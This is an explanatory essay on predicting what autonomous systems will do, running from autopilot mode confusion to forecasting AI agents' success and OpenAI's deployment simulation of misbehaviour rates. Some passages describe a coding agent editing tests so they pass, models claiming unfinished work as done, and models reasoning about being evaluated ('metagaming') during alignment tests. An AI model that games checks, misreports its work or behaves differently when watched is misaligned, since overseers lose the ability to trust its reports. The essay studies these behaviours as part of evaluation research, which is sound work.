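# Predicting what an autonomous system has done and will do next: forecasts, baselines of normal behaviour and the limits of explanation

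## What operators ask of an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include an airliner's autopilot and software that works through a company's bug reports overnight. The operator is the person or team responsible for running the system and for stepping in when needed. Much of an operator's work is watching the system. To know when to step in, the operator needs some idea of what the system is doing, how it came to do that and what it is likely to do next.

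Airline pilots were early to ask three questions about automation that people still quote: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? The questions come from the cockpit observations of Earl Wiener of the University of Miami, who studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757 was one of the jets airlines bought during the 1980s that had computer screens in place of dials and a flight computer that could steer most of a route. According to Wiener's *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), the pilots were enthusiastic on the whole but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload and their errors.

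A fourth question concerns the past, and sources differ on whether it came from Wiener. *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, a set of NASA slides, attributes only three questions to him. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, credits him with four, including "how did I get here". *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, by Woods and Sarter (1998), extends his list and includes "How did I get into this mode?" among the questions. This question needs a different kind of answer from the others, because operators cannot get it from an instrument panel that displays only the current state.

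### A climb through 5,000 feet

Pilots ask these questions when the aircraft does something they did not expect. Woods and Sarter call this an automation surprise, in which the automation acts, or fails to act, and the crew had misunderstood what it was set up to do. Often the crew is mistaken about the mode, a setting that changes how the machine responds, so that the same button can have different effects at different times. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) defines mode confusion as a situation in which the system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes.

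Rushby works through a case that Everett Palmer of NASA first reported. Twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach, and air traffic control then cleared it to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there.

The autopilot's pitch mode governs how the aircraft climbs, for instance at a fixed vertical speed or at whatever rate keeps a chosen airspeed. The aircraft keeps climbing unless altitude capture is armed, in which case it stops at the altitude on the dial. But close to that altitude, the autopilot automatically enters a special levelling-off pitch mode, which disarms capture.

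| Moment | What happened | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the climb stop at 5,000 ft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of climb | Captain dials in 5,000 ft and a climb of about 2,000 ft a minute | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Passing 4,000 ft | Captain presses the airspeed button | Airspeed | Yes | Yes |
| 3 seconds later | Autopilot changes mode by itself | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| 0.1 seconds after that | Captain turns the climb rate up to about 4,000 ft a minute | Vertical speed | No | No |

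The captain's last adjustment took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode, leaving nothing to end the climb. A few seconds earlier, the same adjustment would have been harmless. The only sign was that one small window on the mode display had changed from "ALT" to blank. The aircraft was climbing at 4,000 feet a minute, so the crew had roughly 15 seconds to notice. As it went through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He levelled it off at about 5,500 feet with the altitude warning sounding.

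His explanation of how the aircraft had reached that state was also wrong, even though he was an experienced observer sitting in front of the instruments and the event had happened only seconds earlier. Capture had armed when he dialled in the altitude, and had disarmed later.

What did he believe? Nobody can read that off directly, so Rushby postulates a plausible belief: once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot cancels it. He then reduces the autopilot to two variables, a pitch mode with four possible values and a yes-or-no for capture, which makes eight combinations. A third variable stands for the pilot's belief that the climb has a limit. Belief and machine agree as long as this holds:

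*pilot believes capture is on = (capture is armed) or (pitch mode is levelling off)*

A search program then tries the pilot's actions and the aircraft's events in every order and prints any sequence that breaks the equation. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) reports that the program found the sequence from the simulator in a fraction of a second. It also found a new surprise in a revised design meant to fix the first, and another in the revision after that. Rushby says he does not know whether his specification matches the real autopilot. The method finds places where a crew could go wrong but does not estimate how often a crew will.

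On the approach to San Francisco in July 2013, the pilot flying Asiana Airlines flight 214 pulled the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle changed to a "HOLD" mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching noticed. The Boeing 777 got too low and too slow and struck a seawall, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, lists the crew's handling of the descent first among the causes. The contributing factors included fatigue, poor supervision, and autoflight systems whose complexity and inadequate documentation made "mode error" more likely.

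Woods and Sarter think surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the user has gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. All three conditions were present in the MD-88 climb. They add that crews seldom learn from the displays that the automation is not doing what they expected. Crews mostly discover it from the aircraft's behaviour, when it flies past the point where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

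### What 202 pilots could explain

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested how common such gaps are by asking 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation did something unexpected. Each pilot received a written questionnaire covering three of five events and was invited to list as many possible causes as they could. The researchers accepted an answer if it named an accurate cause, even if it didn't explain how that cause produced the behaviour. They could use 178 of the questionnaires.

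| Event | Pilots | All their explanations acceptable | None acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft overshoots the radio beam that lines it up with the runway | 89 | 83.1% | 9.0% |
| Aircraft ignores a newly set altitude and keeps climbing | 89 | 49.4% | 41.6% |
| Aircraft will not turn just after takeoff | 178 | 48.3% | 32.0% |
| Aircraft does not join the approach to a changed runway | 89 | 29.2% | 58.4% |
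| Aircraft misses the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 89 | 21.3% | 60.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range of complete and correct answers as 19% to 86%, but those figures match the numbers of pilots in the results (19 of 89 for the descent, 86 of 178 for the takeoff), not the percentages, which run from about 21% to 83%. The range is wide either way. The second event in the table closely resembles the MD-88 climb, and about four in ten pilots had no acceptable explanation for it.

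Mauro and colleagues attribute the differences to complexity. A pilot flying by hand would also overshoot the radio beam on such a sharp turn, so pilots can explain the first event from ordinary flying experience. The two hardest events depend on how the flight computer stores a route and makes its calculations, neither of which the pilot can see. This explanation is plausible, but five events is a small sample, and Mauro and colleagues rank them by complexity only when discussing the results.

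Experience made no detectable difference to the pilots' answers, although captains in the sample averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and first officers about 2,100. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at one large US airline and found that they felt more at ease with the automation the more they had used it. The two studies covered different pilots and used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but an operator's confidence seems to be a poor guide to whether the operator could explain the system.

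The test has limits that could bias its results in either direction. The pilots sat in a discussion session with no aircraft to fly, and the questionnaire told them a surprise had happened, which should have made the job easier than it is in the air. But the researchers counted blank answers as wrong, and some scenarios may not have applied to the type of aircraft a given pilot was flying. The task was also only to explain events, so it did not test prediction directly. Pilots who rated the flight computer as more predictable did explain it better, which is the closest the results come to linking the two. This correlation could mean that understanding a system makes it more predictable, but a questionnaire cannot settle which came first.

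As a remedy, Mauro and colleagues propose that training cover what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. For an autopilot, this is a finite amount of material to learn.

### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

Human-factors researchers call an operator's mental picture of a situation "situation awareness". Mica Endsley's account, which is the standard one, divides it into three levels. The first is perceiving the relevant facts, the second is understanding what they mean together, and the third, projection, is working out what will happen in the near future.

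The pilots' questions fit the levels fairly well. "What is it doing now?" starts at the first level, with somebody reading the mode display, and that can fail in ordinary ways. In one incident report reprinted in Wiener's *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (1993), a captain turning a knob on the approach to Atlanta pushed it in slightly too far, which switched the autopilot from following the runway beam to holding a heading. Neither pilot saw the label change, and the aircraft drifted towards the parallel approach course before they caught it.

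Answering "Why is it doing that?" requires the second level. A label that reads "HDG HLD" helps only a pilot who knows what it implies. Answering "What will it do next?" requires the third level, which depends on the second. In a 2014 guide quoted in Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship* (2020), the Flight Safety Foundation said that a pilot with an accurate mental model of the system can predict what the aircraft will do next in a given mode. The foundation also criticised training for tending to teach which buttons to push instead.

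Designers can also have the system calculate a projection and show it to the operator. The map display of the 757 and 767 draws a three-segment line ahead of the aircraft symbol to show where the aircraft will be in 30, 60 and 90 seconds, and Wiener describes how pilots adjust a turn by watching the line bend. The projection works because the computer can calculate the path from the bank angle, speed and wind.

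The question about the past doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels. Answering it requires understanding facts that someone perceived at the time and remembered, or that a machine recorded. The MD-88 captain guessed because he had missed the one relevant fact.

Endsley's conference talk *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019) makes a related distinction between the explanations and the transparency that designers offer operators. Explanations are often retrospective, focus on "why" and arrive separately from the system's actions. Endsley uses "transparency" to mean real-time information, built into the controls, about what the system is doing, what it will or can do shortly, and its limits. An operator who has only seconds to decide whether to intervene needs transparency.

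### When nobody can list the modes

All of this assumes that somebody knows the rules the system follows. For an autopilot, engineers do, because they wrote its modes and the conditions for switching between them, and a manual can set these out.

A manual helps operators predict a system only if it describes how the system behaves. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pulling back on the control column stops a runaway nose-down movement of the stabilizer (the adjustable surface at the tail) if the autopilot is causing it, but not if the cause is MCAS, an automatic function added for that model. Barshi and colleagues point out that the designers could predict this behaviour completely, but it looked random to a pilot who could not tell which function was active. The manual left out MCAS, although an engineer could have described it. The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, did not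 know that it existed.

A developer cannot write such a page for a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that someone wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside a network until its outputs score well on examples, but it does not produce a table of modes. Endsley noted in her talk that researchers can sometimes extract rules from such a system afterwards. She also said that developers may update it monthly, weekly or even daily, so training operators once is not enough.

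The learned systems that matter most here are agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps to complete a task. The model by itself only produces text, and an ordinary program around it turns some of that text into actions. Suppose an operator gives an agent the instruction to find out why last night's backup failed and to fix it. The run goes like this:

1. The surrounding program sends the model the instruction, together with a list of the tools it may use.
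2. The model writes a reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer (another name is chain of thought). Here it might be a few sentences concluding that the backup log is the place to start.
3. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to open the log.
4. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the text so far. The log reports a full disk.
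5. The model receives the whole enlarged text and writes its next trace and its next call, perhaps a command to delete old files. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

The transcript is the step-by-step record of one run, including its inputs, tool calls, outputs and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning. A monitor is a person or program that watches a system's behaviour and raises alerts. An agent's monitor may be an engineer who reads transcripts, or a second language model that reads them during the run.

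A transcript is in some ways a better record than the MD-88 captain had. It preserves the order of events, and an operator can scroll back to the step where things went wrong. But it omits the numerical activity in the network that produced each step, and any effect of a tool call that the tool did not report back. If a command deleted the only good copy of some data, the transcript may contain only a message that the command succeeded.

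The analogy with the cockpit fails for prediction. The network's weights usually stay fixed during a run, so the next step depends on the text so far and, typically, on a random draw among likely continuations. The text corresponds to the autopilot's pitch mode and capture setting. Rushby had eight combinations to search, and he mentions that programs like the one he used routinely handle tens of millions of states. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces can meet 10<sup>50</sup> different sequences of just ten pieces. Most of those are gibberish, and Rushby also shrank his problem by ignoring details such as the exact altitude. Someone could try to group an agent's situations in the same way, but there is no guarantee that the network will treat two texts alike just because a person would group them together.

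The four things that Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn about each mode are a fair test of what an operator can know about the backup agent before it runs. The operator knows what the agent controls, having chosen its tools and permissions, and knows that the data it uses are the text and whatever the tools return. The agent's target is less certain, because the operator states a goal in the instruction, but what the network does with that instruction depends on its training. The operator cannot look up what the agent will do when it meets an obstacle, such as a full disk, so any prediction made before the run has to be a probability. The reasoning trace may offer an account of why the agent chose to delete files, but people have to test whether that account is true and whether it helps anyone predict the next run.

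## What it means for a system to be predictable

A forecast is a probability or rate that someone states before anyone knows the outcome, so that others can check it afterwards. Operators of a learned system depend on forecasts because they have no list of modes to consult. Broadly, a system is predictable if people can make good forecasts about it, but that leaves open what makes a forecast good and which facts about the system it should cover.

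*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues for making predictable AI a research field, defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a system's "validity indicators". These are measurable outcomes, such as whether the system completes its task and whether it does so safely. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car about to set off for the mountains in rain and fog. The passengers want to know whether they will arrive safely, and they don't need a forecast of each steering movement.

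The paper therefore distinguishes the base system, which does the task (in this case driving), from a predictor, which estimates the probability that the base system will succeed. It calls the predictor the "alt" system, short for alternative. The predictor could be a person, the base system rating its own chances, or a separate model trained on records of past successes and failures. A separate model can use information that the base system lacks, such as how other systems did on similar tasks.

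For a given set of candidate predictors, the definition comes down to this:

*unpredictability = the lowest average loss that any of those predictors can achieve*

How predictable a system is depends on the set of predictors considered and on the loss, which measures how far each forecast was from what happened. The set might contain every predictor that a team could train with a certain amount of data and computing power. A system that its operator can't predict can therefore be predictable to a developer with more data or computing power. *PredictaBoard* (2025) applies this idea in a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that scores pairs of a language model and a predictor. Researchers can improve a pair by improving either the model or the predictor.

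### Two systems that fail one task in ten

Suppose systems A and B each fail 10% of their tasks. A fails at random, while B fails on exactly the tasks that take longer than an hour, which make up a tenth of the total. The two are equally reliable, and an operator who looks only at success rates cannot tell them apart.

The Brier score is a common measure of loss. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over all the tasks. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

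For A, the best anyone can do is to say 90% every time. On nine tasks in ten the loss is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and on the tenth it is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81:

*0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09*

For B, a forecaster who knows how long each task takes can forecast 100% for the short ones and 0% for the long ones, which gives a score of 0.

| Forecaster | Brier score on A | Brier score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
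| Says 100% every time | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Says 90% every time | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Says 100% for short tasks, 0% for long ones | 0.18 | 0 |

A forecaster is calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 90% of the tasks rated at 90% should succeed. Someone who says 90% every time is perfectly calibrated on both systems, but those forecasts don't help an operator of B decide which tasks to take away from it. A good forecaster also has to separate likely failures from likely successes, and the Brier score rewards both skills.

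*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports figures from a competition in which software agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. Always predicting the more common outcome gave a Brier score of 0.453. Predicting the overall success rate each time lowered it to 0.248, and using each agent's success rate lowered it to 0.176. A predictor given the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and vertical position reached 0.154. Most of the improvement came from using average success rates, and the details of the task added a little more.

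B's operator can hand every long task to a person, and B then never fails. The paper calls the conditions in which results are predicted to be valid the "validity envelope", and for B this covers every task under an hour. A has no such region, because no way of choosing tasks raises its success rate above 90%. The paper also describes a test of four versions of GPT-3, an early language model, on cleaning data. Refusing tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1% removed 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

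Predictability alone is a poor goal, since someone who knows that a system always fails can predict its results perfectly, with a Brier score of 0. The paper therefore recommends that developers balance predictability against performance.

### Forecasting success task by task

Real systems fall somewhere between A and B, and researchers have started to measure where. They mostly report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen success a better chance of succeeding than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, which no predictor could beat on A in the long run. Perfect separation scores 1, which is possible on B.

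*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics that grade how much a question demands of, for example, logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, from 0 to "5 or above". A language model used the rubrics to grade 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, adding a rating of how hard each answer was to guess. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate from these 19 numbers alone whether the model would answer a question correctly.

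Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, made forecasts for coding agents, borrowing a method from the design of school examinations. Every agent has an ability and every task a difficulty, on the same scale, and the probability of success depends on the gap:

*P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)*

An agent whose ability is one point above a task's difficulty has a 73% chance of solving it, and an agent one point below has a 27% chance. An agent's ability is the sum of one number for its language model and another for the program around it. The researchers estimated the difficulty of a task that no agent had tried from its description, the existing code, the tests and the reference solution.

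| AUROC on | Zhou and colleagues, 15 language models | Ge and colleagues, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen items from familiar benchmarks | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Entirely new kinds of task | 0.81 | not tested |
| Entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.74 |

These predictors are clearly useful but far from perfect. Zhou and colleagues also found good calibration: stated and observed frequencies differed by an average of 1 percentage point on familiar benchmarks and 4 on new ones. The models they studied date from early 2025 or before and were answering questions, not acting over many steps. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version that appeared in *Nature* in 2026, reports about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The preprint gives 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models, but these figures are AUROCs, which don't measure accuracy.

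The coding results slightly overstate how well the method would work for an operator, who has no reference solution for a new bug report. When Ge and colleagues graded tasks from the problem statement alone, AUROC on the familiar benchmarks was between 0.71 and 0.79. Some of that score comes from knowing which agents are strong, since a baseline that ignored the task scored between 0.66 and 0.73.

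A predictor can also have a high AUROC without being able to tell which attempts at a given task will succeed. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bugs in Django, a web framework. One agent tried to fix each bug ten times, succeeding nine times on the first bug and once on the second. Without looking at the runs, a predictor could give every attempt at the first bug a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance. Of the 100 possible pairs of one success and one failure, it would rank 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and tie on the 18 pairs that come from the same bug. Its AUROC would be 0.90 overall, but 0.5 within either bug, which is no better than chance.

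Its Brier score is 0.09, the same as system A's. This agent is like B when the operator is choosing between tasks, and like A once a task is under way.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined benchmarks containing tens of thousands of recorded runs. More than 99.93% of the pairs of runs used to calculate the usual AUROC came from different combinations of task and model. When the researchers compared only runs of the same task by the same model, monitors reading the early part of a run had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. Scores rose later in the run. The researchers estimate that stopping runs early saves resources only once this AUROC reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Current predictors can therefore help an operator decide which tasks to give an agent, but they are a poor basis for stopping a run early.

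An operator can ask an agent to estimate its own chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three leading models of late 2025 did this for 100 hard coding tasks. After reviewing the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 77%, when the true success rate was 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex gave 73% against 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 61% against 27%. A standard statistical correction cut GPT's average calibration gap from 0.42 to 0.01, but it rescales the forecasts without changing their order. It therefore did not improve the AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. The AUROC was 0.58, which the small sample could not distinguish from chance.

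Newer models are still overconfident, at least those that *Blind Spots* (2026) compared on command-line tasks. Every model's predicted success rate was higher than its actual rate, by 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Training can help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched its results in text-based games. The trained agent predicted sooner which tasks it would fail, but not which individual attempts.

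### Determinism, understanding and the feeling of knowing

A deterministic system always does the same thing in the same circumstances, but it can still be hard to predict, though people often assume otherwise. The autopilot in the MD-88 climb followed fixed rules and still surprised its crew. With unlimited computing power, somebody could in principle predict any deterministic program perfectly, but whether a system is predictable to its operator depends on the operator's own means. Randomness doesn't rule out prediction either, since anyone can forecast the proportion of heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin to within a couple of percentage points.

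Someone can understand how a system works without being able to predict when it will be right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a program that puts the same label on everything, such as calling every photograph a cat. Anyone can understand the program and predict its output, but predicting where it will be wrong requires knowing which photographs show cats, which is the problem the program was supposed to solve.

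People may also feel able to predict a system, and that feeling may not match their ability. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a questionnaire to measure it. They first asked 40 online workers what it means to understand an AI system or to feel able to predict one. They then wrote 60 statements based on the answers and on theories of uncertainty. Six experts rated the statements for relevance and clarity, and 25 more workers paraphrased them to expose ambiguities. This reduced the list to 12 statements, and the final questionnaire has six, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" and "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior". People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

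To cut the list of questions from 12 to six and test the result, the researchers showed 200 people an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Its five versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the system's answers were. Scores differed between the versions broadly as intended. People's answers to the six questions agreed very closely (a reliability of 0.96 out of 1). The researchers had designed the questions to cover three aspects of predictability: having seen enough examples, the system's consistency, and an overall sense of being able to predict it. Scores for the three aspects correlated at 0.88 to 0.90, so in practice the questionnaire measures a single feeling.

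Another 200 people studied 20 outputs of a real program that judges whether a restaurant review is positive, and predicted its answers to new reviews. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people's predictions got worse, but they felt just as able to predict it. People also felt more able to predict the program when heat maps showed which words mattered than when bar charts gave the same information, but their predictions were no better. The simple correlation between feeling and accuracy was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, though a more flexible analysis that held trust and other factors fixed found a modest link. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people fell back on their own judgement of the reviews, which they could not do with abstract shapes. If that is right, people's sense of how well they can predict a system may be especially unreliable for language-model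 agents, because operators can read every word the agents write.

### Record, design and goals

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways people predict what a system will do. In the physical stance, they work from what it is made of and the laws of nature. In the design stance, they assume it will work as its makers intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and ask what such an agent would do.

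For a neural network, the closest equivalent to the physical stance is to compute the output by running a copy of the model on the same text. This predicts one step exactly if the operator also controls the random draw. Forecasting a whole run would also require the result of every tool call, and those calls may return different results in a rehearsal. A rehearsal also takes about as much computation as the run itself.

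Most people fall back on the system's past record. None of Dennett's stances quite covers this method, because it requires no theory of the system. Nearly every predictor described so far relies on it. A record is informative only while new cases resemble old ones, and the falling scores on new benchmarks show how quickly it becomes less useful. The resemblance can also mislead. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied widely between tasks drawn from the same dataset, so doing well on one was weak evidence about the next. The operator also has to choose which past cases to compare with, and a new version of the model may make the old record obsolete.

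The design stance works for parts of an agent. Engineers wrote the program around the model, so an operator can be confident that an agent without a delete command will not call one. Within the limits set by that program, the agent's choice of action comes from training. A forecast based on the developers' stated aims for that training assumes that the training achieved them.

An observer can forecast a system's behaviour from its goals without knowing how it works, but the forecast goes wrong if the system pursues a different goal. Suppose that developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests. An observer who assumes that its goal is to write correct programs will predict most of its behaviour well, but will be surprised when the agent finds that it can edit the tests. Up to that point, the record fits both the goal of writing correct programs and the goal of passing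 the tests. Dennett's approach also assumes that a system is rational enough to act on its goals. The coding agents that failed at least two thirds of their tasks often did so because they wrote faulty code, and there is no need to suppose that they had a hidden aim.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A chess engine is the strongest case for predicting a system from its goals. An amateur who plays a top engine can't predict what it will do on move 20. Anyone who could reliably predict its moves could play as well as it does by making those moves. But the amateur can be nearly certain that the engine will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a system becomes better than its observers at reaching a goal, they become less sure of its individual actions and more sure of the outcome.

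This counts as predictability under the definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which concerns results rather than every step. But the forecast depends on more than the engine's goal. The amateur is confident partly because he or she knows that engines of this kind have beaten stronger players many times. By the same reasoning, we would forecast failure for an agent that completes a third of its tasks.

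An operator often needs to predict how a system will reach its goal, as well as whether it will. The method hardly matters in chess, because the rules allow only moves on the board and any legal route to checkmate is as good as another. But the backup agent described earlier could get the backup running by compressing old logs or by deleting the only good copy of some data, and a forecast that it will succeed would be correct in either case.

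One reply is to count the means as part of the outcome, and forecast whether the agent will fix the backup without destroying anything irreplaceable. The framework allows this, since safety is one of its indicators. But the operator has to think of the harmful methods beforehand, which is harder when the system is good at finding methods the operator would miss. Another option is to restrict the agent's tools until, as in chess, every permitted move is acceptable. This works but rules out some useful solutions. The objection still applies wherever an agent's permissions allow actions its operator would not accept.

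### The next action, the rate and the worst case

Whether a system is predictable also depends on what the forecast is about. An operator watching the backup agent may want to know its next action, such as deleting files. A company that runs the agent 1,000 times a month may care more about how often it wrongly deletes files. Someone deciding whether to connect the agent to a hospital's records has to consider the worst thing it could plausibly do.

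A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Nobody can predict whether A will fail its next task, but if its failures are independent of one another, it will almost always fail between 80 and 120 of its next 1,000. B's operator can predict its next result with certainty from the length of the task, but B's failure rate depends on the work it gets. If the share of long tasks rises from 10% to 30%, B's failures triple, while A's rate stays the same. Forecasting how often a new model will misbehave involves the same problem, because it requires predicting how people will use the model as well as how the model will behave.

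Neither the success of the next task nor the failure rate shows how bad a failure can be. A's failures might all be unfinished jobs, or one in a thousand of them might wipe a disk. In the second case, A would wipe a disk in one task in 10,000. A forecaster who said "no disk will be wiped" every time would miss every wipe but still earn a Brier score of 0.0001, where 0 is perfect.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that someone with a predictor for individual tasks can search for the worst cases by applying it to many possible situations and picking out those with the lowest forecasts. This takes much less work than running the system in all of them. But a predictor learns from recorded outcomes, so the search will tend to find failures like those already on record. If no disk has been wiped yet, the records give the predictor little basis for rating any task as likely to wipe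 one.

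## Forecasting how often a new model will misbehave

A developer about to release a new language model has no record of how it behaves with real users. The previous model's record is a poor substitute if the new model behaves differently. Developers have mostly relied on tests that use difficult or invented prompts, which can show that a model is capable of misbehaving but not how often it will.

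In June 2026 OpenAI described deployment simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. The new model responds to real conversations people had with the old one, and researchers count how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on the company's ChatGPT models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the rest concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model hasn't done.

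### Why ordinary tests mislead

One of OpenAI's regular tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It is a sensible way to check known weak spots, but its failure rates are far higher than those in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts, while in real use harassment appeared in 63 of every 100,000 replies, a rate more than 300 times lower.

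Test scores and real rates often don't rise and fall together, so a developer can't reliably correct the scores by rescaling them. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the test failure rate on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. On extremism, all four models had a test failure rate of 0.0%, even though the real rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

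A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also used monitors to search the reasoning traces for explicit statements that the model was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about grading or oversight.

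| Source of conversations | Identified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
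| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The first column matters least, although it looks dramatic. The copy relied mostly on the format, such as an exam-style question, and a model that recognises a mathematics exam has no obvious reason to behave differently. The other columns are more worrying for tests of alignment, where a model could have a reason to behave well only while someone is checking. These columns count only awareness that the model writes down in its reasoning, so they would miss any that it leaves unstated.

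OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. References to being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

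The two problems don't affect every test equally. Challenging Prompts come from real conversations, so they give a model fewer signs that it is being tested, but the way they are selected makes them unrepresentative. Deployment simulation is meant to avoid both problems by using real conversations chosen at random.

### How the simulation works

Suppose a GPT-5.2 user discusses tax rates with ChatGPT and then asks for 17.5% of a sum. The procedure goes like this:

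1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after software has removed identifying information. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's calculation.
2. The new model writes its own reply to the same message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
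4. The researchers write instructions for a grader, which is another language model, on how to recognise each category, and then freeze them. The grader labels every reply, and the proportion it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

This method measures the new model's behaviour directly and assumes people will use that model much as they used the old one. It forecasts how often the grader will flag replies, so if the grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast can look accurate even though the model lies twice as often as predicted.

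The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, including some 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not apply to those uses.

The method also stops after one reply. In real use, a strange answer may prompt the user to object, and the conversation then departs from the old one. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns made no meaningful difference in preliminary experiments. Simulating longer exchanges also requires a convincing imitation of the user. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes a way to test such imitations on recorded coding sessions, partly by checking whether the simulated user prefers an agent that avoids actions the real user objected to.

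### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026. The paper relies on new forecasts, which OpenAI filed on April 20, after it had released the model and made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they made the forecasts without knowing the outcome. However, a developer deciding whether to release a model would need all of its forecasts before release.

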